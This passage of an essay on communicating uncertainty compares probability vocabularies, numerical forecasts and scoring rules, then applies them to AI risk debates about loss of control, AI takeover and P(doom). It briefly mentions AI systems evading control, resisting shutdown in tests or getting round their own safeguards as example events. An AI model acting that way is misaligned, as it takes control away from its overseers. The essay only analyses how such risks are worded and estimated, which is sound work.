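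Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts. They built a list from the answers of 34 Canadians and tested it on 27 Britons. The British analysts' own readings of the phrases fell within the ranges in the membership-function version 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American list and 56% for the list that British defence intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, their readings were closer to the American definitions than to their own employer's. With so few people, the exact percentages could easily be wrong, although the gap is large.

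The UK government states that the terms in its present yardstick match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Kucharski's quiz suggests that some of them don't. The median answers for "unlikely", "highly unlikely" and "realistic possibility" were outside the official ranges, while those for the other four terms were inside them. However, the quiz showed phrases without context, and the yardstick is meant for readers of full assessments.

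An organisation gains more from redrawing its list if the old one was far from ordinary usage. Wintle and colleagues also built a list from their participants' answers, and it was close to Directive 203, apart from somewhat wider ranges in the centre and at the ends. That fits their main experiment, where 59% of best estimates were right even without a guide. A list like the IPCC's has much more room for improvement. But Ho and colleagues warn that no single list will suit every subject, since patients may read "unlikely" differently for a mild painkiller and for an experimental drug.

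Ordinary usage is least helpful for very small probabilities. Ho and colleagues asked the Canadian analysts which number best fitted "remote chance", and the average was 23%, slightly higher than for "very unlikely". A few very high answers probably raised that average, but the analysts' curves for the two phrases were practically the same. A list based on this usage would have no separate word for a risk of one in a hundred or less. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for narrow ranges at the ends of the scale, such as 0–1%. Few readers would guess such a meaning from the word, so the writer would have to print the number beside it every time.

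## Using numbers in place of words

If a writer has to print the number every time, the word beside it may be unnecessary. The stronger remedy is to state only a probability, such as 30%, or a range, such as 20–40%.

Sometimes people have a numerical estimate but report it in words. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the chiefs agreed that the chance of success was about 30%, but their written report said only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved what became the Bay of Pigs invasion. Including the 30% estimate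 in the report could have prevented the misunderstanding.

Readers of American intelligence seldom saw such figures either. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a review of 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates written between 1964 and 1994. Only 4% used any numbers to express uncertainty, and 18% gave no indication of how uncertain their forecasts were.

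### Scoring a forecast

Besides being clearer, numbers can be checked against events. This is usually done with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who saw a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2017. Assad kept it, so the forecast would score (0 − 0.6)², or 0.36. If he had lost it, the score would have been (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

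A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since good 60% forecasts will fail about four times in ten. Over many forecasts, luck matters less. If events of some kind happen with probability p and a forecaster always states f, her average score will approach p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. If she says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, her average will approach 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, whereas saying 80% would bring it to 0.16. She therefore can't expect to gain by exaggerating or by hedging towards 50%.

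Nobody can calculate a Brier score from a probability word alone. American intelligence analysts are supposed to use "likely" for 55–80%. If a "likely" event happens, an analyst who meant 55% should get a score of 0.20 and one who meant 80% should get 0.04, but a scorer who has only the word can't know which score to give.

### Barnes's trial in Canada

The Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government, wrote "very unlikely (1/10)" during a trial run by the division's head, Alan Barnes. His analysts chose from nine values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of ten.

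The behavioural scientist David Mandel, who worked with Barnes on the results, explains in Policy Options that each number corresponded to a particular word and appeared only in the division's internal drafts. The finished reports contained only the words. The numbers reminded analysts what the words were supposed to mean and made it possible to score the forecasts later. So the trial was closer to using a defined vocabulary with good record-keeping than to testing how readers respond to numbers.

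Even so, analysts were reluctant to use numbers, partly because the figures might look too scientific. According to Dhami, who draws on Barnes's account, they also found it hard to calculate a figure for events they knew too little about and feared that managers would use the numbers to judge their performance.

That last fear was reasonable, because Barnes did score the forecasts, but the scores were good. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 3,881 judgements that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. About 60% of these were straightforward forecasts. The others explained past or current events, or predicted what would follow if something else happened first. The final set contained 1,514 forecasts that had both a numerical probability and a clear outcome.

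The average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

- Someone who knew how often the forecast events happened overall, and gave that same percentage every time, would have scored 0.240.
- The analysts improved on this by 0.182 because they could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't.
- They lost 0.016 because their percentages didn't quite match how often the events occurred.

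Excluding the few forecasts of exactly 50%, the analysts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Their forecasts would have matched events better if they had written 90% instead of 75%, and 100% instead of 90%. Adjusting the whole scale this way cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from about 13 percentage points to 5.

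The trial shows that experts can attach numbers to messy political questions for years and do well. It had no comparison group of analysts who used words alone, so it doesn't show that numbers made anyone a better forecaster. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that examined 3,622 forecasts, also found them well calibrated but underconfident, and found no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

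Mandel and Barnes had to exclude about 16% of the forecasts because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too imprecise to translate into numbers. A forecast with a number is no easier to check than one without if people can't agree on whether the event happened. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were excluded because they had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough.

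### How much precision is worth keeping

Barnes's analysts could choose from only nine values. Friedman and colleagues tested whether finer distinctions contain useful information, using a much larger set of forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date, and could give any whole percentage. The researchers analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

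Researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. A forecast of 60% for events that happen 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.24. American analysts would call 60% "likely", and the middle of that range is 67.5%. Rounding to 67.5% adds 0.075², or about 0.006, which makes the score 2% worse. With only two categories, below and above 50%, the forecast becomes 75% and the score gets 9% worse.

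The two-category version stands for phrases such as "we judge that", which imply only that a claim is probably true. The three-category version stands for low, moderate and high confidence, which official reports often use as if they were probabilities. The table shows the loss of accuracy on the median question.

| Forecasters | Current US list of seven terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
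|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The average losses for superforecasters are larger, at 562% with two categories, but they are misleading. Superforecasters were often nearly certain and right, so their scores were close to zero and even a small increase is a large percentage. For example, a forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high but still good.

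Friedman and colleagues stress that rounding consistently made forecasts worse, even with the current American list. For most forecasters, though, a loss of less than 1% is too small to be a strong reason to abandon a well-designed vocabulary. A better reason is that readers misunderstand the vocabulary. The calculation assumes that readers take "likely" to mean exactly 67.5%. Being 20 percentage points off the right probability adds 0.04 to the expected score, about seven times the loss from rounding 60% to 67.5%.

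Making fine distinctions didn't depend on being good at mathematics. After accounting for general forecasting skill, neither education nor numeracy test scores predicted whose forecasts lost the most accuracy when rounded. People who had an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, did make finer distinctions, so Kent's "poets" may be able to learn. But the average forecast was made only 76 days before the question closed, so the tournament can't show how much detail is justified in forecasts of events many years away.

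### What readers take from a number

The tournament measured what forecasters know, and Barnes's readers never saw his numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested readers directly with NATO's list, which defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. All 1,202 participants first saw the list, a quarter of them without the numbers. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone, and participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

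| Format of the forecast | Best estimates inside the NATO range | Answers of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 40% | 23% |
| Word and range | 69% | 6% |
| Range alone | 69% | 3% |

People understood the forecast just as well without the word, but much less well without the number. Among people who saw only a word, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, although they had read the definitions moments earlier. That is much worse than in Kucharski's quiz, where the medians were 75% and 20%. The scenario may partly explain this, since a forecast about *half* the civilians could have prompted people to answer 50%. But about one in nine of those who saw only a word gave a best estimate within a point of 50%, with almost no margin on either side. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people don't connect probability words with numbers at all.

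Numbers didn't fully solve the problem. Almost a third of people who saw only "60–90%" or "10–40%" gave a best estimate outside that range, as some people did in the tests of bracketed ranges.

Mandel and Irwin give two reasons to use a range alone, even though adding a word may make the text more readable. First, in "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word, so an analyst whose own estimate is 80–85% can't express that. A range alone can describe the analyst's actual uncertainty about the event. Second, the word may distort how readers interpret the number. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of side effects from a cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when a word such as "common" accompanied it.

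### Objections to numbers

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, objects that numbers give a false impression of precision. He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's "greater conviction". Friedman and colleagues offer a partial answer. For each question, they looked for the smallest number of equal categories at which rounding forecasts no longer detectably reduced their accuracy. The average was about six, and about eleven for individual superforecasters. Eleven categories are each about nine percentage points wide, so the ten-point gap in Lowenthal's example is about the finest distinction the superforecasters could support. Even they showed little sign of distinguishing 61% from 64%, though the test was deliberately cautious.

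This is a good reason to round numbers but not to replace them with words, because "about 70%" implies no more precision than its author intends. A writer who is less sure can give a range, though readers tend to settle on whichever part of it suits their existing views. Mandel and Irwin cite evidence that giving a best estimate as well reduces this tendency, as in "about 70%, and probably between 50% and 85%". A best estimate also helps readers who find ranges unhelpful. Dhami and Mandel report in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that people reading about food risks preferred single figures, and that some policymakers have asked for them.

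A related worry is that readers will mistake a guess for a calculation. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided exact numbers because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". Such a mistake should make decision-makers bolder, but in survey experiments, national security professionals who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. When the professionals had to produce estimates themselves, however, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weakest forecasters. Numbers may therefore be safer for readers than for writers, at least until the writers have had some practice and feedback.

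Readers can also give numbers too little weight. A writer in Washington Monthly describes reading dozens of reports from a company whose house style required probabilities. The figures seemed "plucked out of the air", with less thought behind them than the text, and the writer started to ignore them. This is one person's experience, but it shows a risk of making numbers compulsory. Publishing the forecasters' scores would help readers see whose numbers were worth their attention.

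Scores would not protect a forecaster from unfair blame for a single event. Someone who says there is a 30% chance of war will look wrong if war breaks out, although that should happen in three cases out of ten. Someone who says only that war "could" happen can't be wrong either way, and can still take credit if it breaks out. Dhami and Mandel note that vague words help people keep their credibility after a bad prediction. An organisation that makes hundreds of forecasts can address the problem by judging them together, as Barnes did, and his analysts did well. Mandel and Barnes suspect that fear of blame still contributed to the analysts' underconfidence, which was greatest when the stakes were high. A commentator who makes one famous prediction has no such record, so vagueness remains safer.

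Most people also prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, which researchers call the preference paradox. Words come more naturally to speakers, who already know what they mean, while the listener is left to interpret them. Doctors had a weaker preference for words when they described a drug's more severe side effects than when they described its milder ones. Mandel and Irwin accept that words are a sensible choice when ease matters more than clarity. When someone will use an estimate to make an important decision, the listener's preference should count for more.

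Some organisations defend using words on the grounds that they help readers who struggle with numbers. Mandel and Irwin found that people with poor numeracy were worse overall at matching the official meanings, and they conclude that defined vocabularies don't serve these readers well either. A table that defines "unlikely" using 10% and 20% probably won't help someone who can't compare those figures.

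### Very small and very large probabilities

Ordinary English has no reliable words for very small chances, so numbers should work much better than words near the ends of the probability scale. But people find these numbers the hardest to produce.

Numbers can be imprecise too, partly because forecasters round them. In the forecasting tournament, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. Rounding to a multiple of five does little harm to an estimate of 62%, but it turns a 2% risk into either zero or 5%, more than double its size.

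Nearly a fifth of the tournament forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Taken literally, these mean that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Most of these forecasters probably meant "very close to certain", but certainty and near-certainty differ greatly when the event is a catastrophe.

How people are asked for a probability can also change their answer. Suppose everyone in a group thinks the chance of some disaster is 1 in 10,000, but the survey accepts only whole percentages. Each person must either deny the risk by answering 0% or exaggerate it a hundredfold by answering 1%. If half choose each, the average is 0.5%, fifty times what everybody believes. The lowest answer above zero on Barnes's scale was 10%, so his analysts couldn't have expressed such a belief. The sceptical forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% could do so only because they were allowed to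 use decimals.

A survey can avoid this by asking "One chance in how many?" People can then give answers as small as they like, but this may create the opposite error. Someone with no feel for tiny probabilities can write "one in a million" as easily as "one in a thousand", though the first is a thousand times smaller. Asking the same person both ways, and then about any mismatch, would at least reveal whether a small number reflects a considered belief or the layout of the form.

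Precise probabilities near 0% or 100% are useful only from some forecasters. Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts between 0% and about 14% to 7%, and rounded those at the top of the scale in the same way. This made superforecasters' scores 32% worse on the median question, so their distinctions between numbers such as 1% and 10% contained information. Ordinary forecasters' scores improved very slightly, apparently because many of them had been too sure of themselves and 7% was a better forecast than the number they had chosen.

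The Brier score is poor at checking tiny probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001 if it doesn't happen, and 0.980 and 0.998 if it does. Either way, the scores are almost the same, even though the forecasts differ tenfold. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, separates them better. If the event happens, the forecasters score −4.6 and −6.9, where higher is better. A forecaster who said 0% would get minus infinity if the event happened, so Friedman and colleagues had to change every 0% to 1% before using this method.

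No scoring rule can make up for a lack of cases, and nobody can collect a hundred comparable catastrophes. Even with a hundred cases, an observer might still not know which of two forecasters was right. If one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance and the other gives each a 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one event happens is 63% if the first is right and about 10% if the second is right.

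Very high probabilities are also hard to compare. "99% safe" and "99.9% safe" look almost identical, but the risk is ten times as high in the first. Writers can make the difference clear by giving the chance of failure instead, as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

Ranges need particular care when probabilities are extreme. A reader who wants a single figure from "0.1–1%" might average the two ends and get 0.55%, or might think in ratios and choose about 0.3%, which is roughly three times the lower end and a third of the upper. Neither reading is wrong, and the writer can show which figure is meant by adding a best estimate.

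## Whether these remedies would work in the alignment debate

Intelligence agencies had five advantages when they introduced defined vocabularies and numerical forecasts, and climate scientists had some of them:

- An editor could enforce the rule. American agencies must train analysts in their list and check reports against it.
- Writers knew their readers, who were mostly officials they could brief on what the words meant.
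- Writers could define most events well enough for people to agree later on whether they had happened.
- Many outcomes arrived within months or a few years, so somebody could score the forecasts.
- Most probabilities were not extreme, so a list of about seven terms could cover them.

Kent and the IPCC had these advantages only in part. Kent couldn't make the Director of Central Intelligence follow his table, and the IPCC writes for readers around the world.

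Editors could impose a rule about probability words in developers' risk reports, international assessments and government papers, but people also argue about alignment in forums, podcasts and newspapers, which have no common editor to impose one.

### Documents with an editor

Anthropic could attach a range to "very low" in its next Risk Report without asking anyone's permission. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which called three incompatible futures "plausible", gives its writers similar freedom. More than 30 people wrote it under a single Chair, with full discretion over its content. Outside specialists and the report's international advisers commented on drafts, but the writers decided which comments to accept. Kent's Office had less control over its wording, because a committee of agency representatives revised its estimates.

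An international assessment also has good reason to state odds clearly. Governments started this series so that institutions could respond to AI risks in proportion to "their severity and likelihood". Yet the 2026 executive summary gives no likelihood for loss of control, one of the most serious risks it covers.

The 2025 edition did describe expert opinion on that question in words, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the passage. Some experts considered loss of control within the next several years "implausible", some "likely to occur", and others "a modest-likelihood risk".

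Defining those three terms would help less than it seems to, because readers would learn roughly what each camp believed but not how large it was. If 5% of experts thought loss of control was likely, a minister might dismiss them as outliers. That would be much harder to do if 40% thought so. A short table of answers to one survey question would show both the odds experts give and how much they disagree.

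A defined vocabulary would do more for the writers' own judgements. The 2026 summary says that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", but it also says that some AI risks are already causing documented harm. The writers must have been almost certain that the measures would fail to prevent some incidents, yet most readers take "likely" to mean about 75%. An editor using the British yardstick would have changed the word.

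### What counts as losing control

Ranges are little use if readers don't know which event they apply to. A California law already includes "loss of control" among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess the risk of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes both rules but finds that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer enough support for a common, clear definition of the term.

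*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives two official definitions of loss of control. The European code refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A case can meet one definition but not the other. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies, so nobody can shut the model down everywhere. If every copy still obeys its user, this arguably meets the European definition but clearly doesn't meet the report's.

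*Signals in the Noise* (2026) says that, under the loosest definition, a chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards technically counts as a loss of control. The paper also describes a proposal by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to divide loss of control into three bands. "Deviation" causes harm too small to have national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that people can contain, but with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. One person could call the first almost certain, the second unlikely and the third very unlikely without contradiction.

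Forecasters can also define an event so precisely that it stops mattering. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, more than 1,300 people gave a combined probability of 96% that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept the 96% but argue that exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers. Alignment forecasts face the same trade-off. Anyone could check whether a model resisted being shut down in a particular test, but people mainly want to know whether developers will keep control of much more capable systems outside the laboratory.

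### British assessments that use the yardstick

The British government has already applied its yardstick to AI in two assessments by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

The 2025 assessment shows the yardstick before its key judgements, where readers will probably see it. The key judgements contain seven probability statements. Five use "almost certainly" (95% or more), one uses "highly likely" (80–90%) and one uses "realistic possibility" (40 to under 50%). The wording is stiff in places, as in the statement that AI-enabled tools "will highly likely expand access" to hacking capabilities. Few people would write that unprompted, so it at least suggests that "highly likely" is a technical term, but there is no such clue for "almost certainly".

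Even with an official list, the writers were not always consistent. They judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means 25–35% on the yardstick. In the next sentence, they wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", as if the chance were zero. In the key judgements, they also linked the growing importance of large-scale cyber security to an "almost certain" development, but in a heading in the main text they called that growing importance only "likely" (55–75%).

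The events are often described more vaguely than their probabilities. NCSC judges it "almost certain" that AI will continue to make "elements of cyber intrusion operations" more effective, and any improvement in any element would confirm this. It also sees a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become "more vulnerable" if defences lag, but doesn't say which systems or how much more vulnerable. It would be hard to show that either judgement was wrong.

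An older paper, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, made forecasts that are now due for checking. It said developers were almost certain to release larger and better language models, and they did. It said open-source models were "highly unlikely" to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025, and they didn't. It also said criminals' use of AI was "highly likely" to make scams and fraud more frequent, but nobody can score that forecast properly because the *International AI Safety Report* still found only limited systematic data on how common such harms were.

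The paper's gravest warning is that generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" for attacks, including with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The warning doesn't use the probability yardstick, and "can" doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to succeed.

Neither this paper nor NCSC's 2025 assessment gives odds on alignment. Both focus mainly on what people will do with AI over a few years, where a defined vocabulary has the best chance of working. Even so, NCSC can't count on trained readers, because its intended audience includes sole traders and small businesses, and other people will read its judgements in the press. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* repeats "almost certainly" and "highly likely" without giving their probability ranges.

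### The IPCC's terms on LessWrong

In open debate, anyone who wants a common vocabulary has to persuade other writers to use it. A post on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, proposed that these researchers adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in public statements about risk. Its author thought that most disagreement among the public came from honest confusion, and that terms which had survived thirty years in another controversial field were a natural choice.

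The table lists the ten proposed terms. The last column gives some estimates from the alignment debate, each placed beside the narrowest term that fits it. The estimates concern different events.

| Proposed term | Range (%) | An estimate it would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100 | – |
| Extremely likely | 95–100 | Metaculus on machines matching people in exams by 2040: 96% |
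| Very likely | 90–100 | – |
| Likely | 66–100 | – |
| More likely than not | Above 50 to 100 | Hinton's own impression of the danger: more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66 | Christiano on takeover within three years at full speed: a coin flip |
| Unlikely | 0–33 | Christiano in September on losing control within three years: 15% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10 | Dalrymple on extinction: 5–8% |
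| Extremely unlikely | 0–5 | Experts on an AI catastrophe by 2050: 2% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1 | Sceptical forecasters on an existential catastrophe by 2100: 0.12% |

The author's own main objection was that the list is too coarse at the extremes. If "virtually certain" covers everything from 99% up, writers have no separate word for 99.9% or 99.99%. The author thought writers should probably give numbers in such cases. The same problem affects very small risks.

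The words in the middle of the list may be a bigger obstacle. Under this scheme, Christiano's risk of roughly 10% over the next year, which he called "pretty severe", would be labelled "very unlikely". Readers tend to take "unlikely" as a rebuttal of people who worry, so researchers who want the public to worry have a strong reason to avoid it. No one can make a forum's contributors use an official word they dislike, as the IPCC can with its authors.

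A better idea in the replies was to print the range or a best estimate in brackets after the word, as in it is "extremely unlikely (0-5%)" that most readers of AI safety papers know the convention. If that guess is right, a list without numbers would fail for the same reason as the IPCC's table, which most readers never look up. The proposal's author agreed that brackets were often an improvement and that numbers alone were usually better still.

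Other contributors pointed to the British yardstick and to a third list, whose ranges were roughly equal in size and didn't overlap. The author preferred the IPCC's overlapping ranges because researchers more often want to claim that something is at least 66% likely than that it is 56–70% likely. Even a short discussion among sympathetic people thus produced three rival lists. Bracketed numbers avoid this problem because a writer can use them, as Buck Shlegeris did, without waiting for everyone else to agree.

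### P(doom) as a trial of numbers

People in the alignment debate have also tried using numbers alone, exchanging values of P(doom) for years without agreeing on what "doom" means. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the questions they may be answering, such as how likely AI is to kill everyone within 5–10 years, how likely it is to do so within 80–200 years, and how likely everyone is to die soon after somebody builds superintelligence. An answer to the last question leaves out the chance that nobody builds it. Someone who sees a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2035, and a 60% chance that it would then kill everyone, could honestly answer either 60% or 18%.

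A commenter on the essay imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take power away from people without killing them. Alice counts this as doom and gives a P(doom) of 90%. Bob counts only extinction and says 5%. They appear to disagree by 85 points, although they expect nearly the same outcome. *Taboo P(doom)* gives the opposite case, in which two people share a number, but one expects AI to strip humans "for their atoms" and the other expects people to lose influence slowly while living very good lives. Their shared number hides a disagreement about what to prevent, so they would probably want different precautions.

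People also use p(doom) to signal allegiance. According to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, those worried about AI give a high number to show that they belong, while their opponents use the term to mock them. Someone who gives a number may therefore be taking a side as well as estimating a risk.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking for someone's p(doom) is still a quick way to find out where they stand. If an employee of an AI company answered 80%, the conversation could turn to what the employee should do, while an answer below 1% would suggest that the employee probably didn't know the arguments. But a low answer is an unreliable sign of ignorance, because the sceptical forecasters who put the risk at 0.12% had spent weeks discussing the arguments with people who believed them. And if employees know that a low answer makes them look ignorant, some will give a higher one. The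 essay is more convincing when it recommends the number as a way to start a conversation, because the obvious next question is "why?".

People who state their probabilities still disagree about which adjectives fit them. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from a techno-optimist, which puts their limit near 0.015%. The philosopher William MacAskill called himself "optimistic today" at 10–20%, according to *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*. He has also described the risk of AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", with 1–40% as an example. An estimate of 15% falls within both ranges, so someone who gave it might reasonably call the risk high and himself an optimist.

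*Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends naming a specific event when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary phrases such as "It's risky" with everyone else. It argues that campaigners against climate change and nuclear war persuaded the public without centring the discussion on arguments about probability. Plain words may well be enough to get people to take a danger seriously, but they are less useful when people have to decide how much to sacrifice to reduce it.

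### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to numerical probabilities even when the event is clearly defined. They argue that a government can't justify restricting people's freedom with an estimate it can't explain, and they see three ways to support an estimate. Forecasters can count similar past events, but extinction from AI has no close precedent. They can calculate from a theory, as physicists do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. They can also rely on judgement, but then their answers differ enormously.

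In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Both medians would be "a remote chance" on the British yardstick, which would hide a roughly eightfold difference. That is a reason to describe the disagreement in numbers, even if nobody knows which number to believe.

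Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to trust, because ordinary scores barely penalize people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. The researchers calculate that the first forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

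Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes the comparison depend heavily on luck. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. If every question had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore detectable in principle, for example with questions about uncommon accidents. But someone who forecasts accidents well may still forecast AI badly, and better scoring can't rule that out.

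In the reply *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus argues that refusing to give numbers doesn't stop people from making forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and the product manager asks by how much. The reply also cites the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 28 January 2022 President Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility", one of the phrases Kent had tried to ban. The Metaculus forecast had risen from 34% in mid-December to 45% that day. It reached 70% two weeks later, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

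The Ukraine example shows how useful numbers are under good conditions. Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The event and the deadline were clear, and the answer came within three months. Forecasts of extinction from AI have none of these advantages.

Another example in the reply supports using numbers more strongly than its author seems to have noticed. In it, a hypothetical sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if AI enabled a cyber attack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The same beliefs would have sounded consistent if stated in words such as "negligible", "unlikely"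 and "more worried".

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a credence is weak evidence about the world when nobody can explain or check it. It is still good evidence of what someone believes, and replacing it with an adjective wouldn't make the belief better founded. They describe experts turning vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They propose dropping the numbers and choosing policies that help across a range of possible risks. That is sensible where such policies exist, but somebody still has to decide how wide the range should be. A policy that makes sense for any risk from 0.01% to 1% might be far too weak if the risk is 20%.

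### One sentence rewritten

Christiano's warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" is a good candidate for rewording because he supplied most of the missing details himself. The versions below are reconstructions, not his words.

The first step is to define the event:

> There is a high risk that within three years AI systems pursuing goals will run the world, and even the US president will be unable to stop them.

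This definition excludes smaller incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's computers. It also separates takeover from mass death, which Christiano considers "reasonably likely" to accompany it but not certain. Borderline cases remain, since people might not know they couldn't stop a system until they tried, and the definition doesn't make "high" any less vague.

Next come the date and the conditions:

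> If developers keep improving AI as fast as they can, there is a high risk that by 9 November 2029 AI systems pursuing goals will run the world, and even the US president will be unable to stop them.

The three years now start on the evening of the lecture, so someone who reads the sentence in 2028 won't count them from 2028. The condition makes clear that the warning is about what happens if nobody slows down. People could still argue about whether developers had gone as fast as they could.

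The third step replaces "high" with a best estimate and a range. The estimate is Christiano's coin flip, and the range comes from how much he said in 2023 that his answers varied from day to day:

> If developers keep improving AI as fast as they can, there is about a 50% chance (probably between 33% and 66%) that by 9 November 2029 AI systems pursuing goals will run the world, and even the US president will be unable to stop them.

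Readers can now compare the estimate with their own and with the risk they would accept. But they don't know how likely development at full speed is. If that chance is 50%, and the risk would otherwise be 20%, the overall risk is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20%, or 35%. A writer should give that overall figure too, because people can easily leave out the condition when they repeat an estimate. Constantin's headline for the one-year estimate, for instance, included the event, the period and "about 10%" but not the condition about precautions. It also identified Christiano as an OpenAI board member, though he had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

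Someone who asks for a number may still leave it out of the title. Patel had Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, but wrote in the title that we "could be 12 months away" from AIs capable of overthrowing the government.

Lastly, a separate sentence states the confidence and the reason for it:

> Confidence in this estimate is low, because it is a personal judgement with no past cases behind it.

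Readers are now less likely to mistake 50% for the result of a calculation. If Christiano revises the statement next year, they will also be able to tell whether he has changed his estimate or only become surer of it. "Low" is also undefined, though the reason given beside it conveys most of the information. The full version is about four times as long as the original, which is too long for the opening line of a lecture but short enough for a risk report. If the takeover happened, people might not survive to score the forecast.
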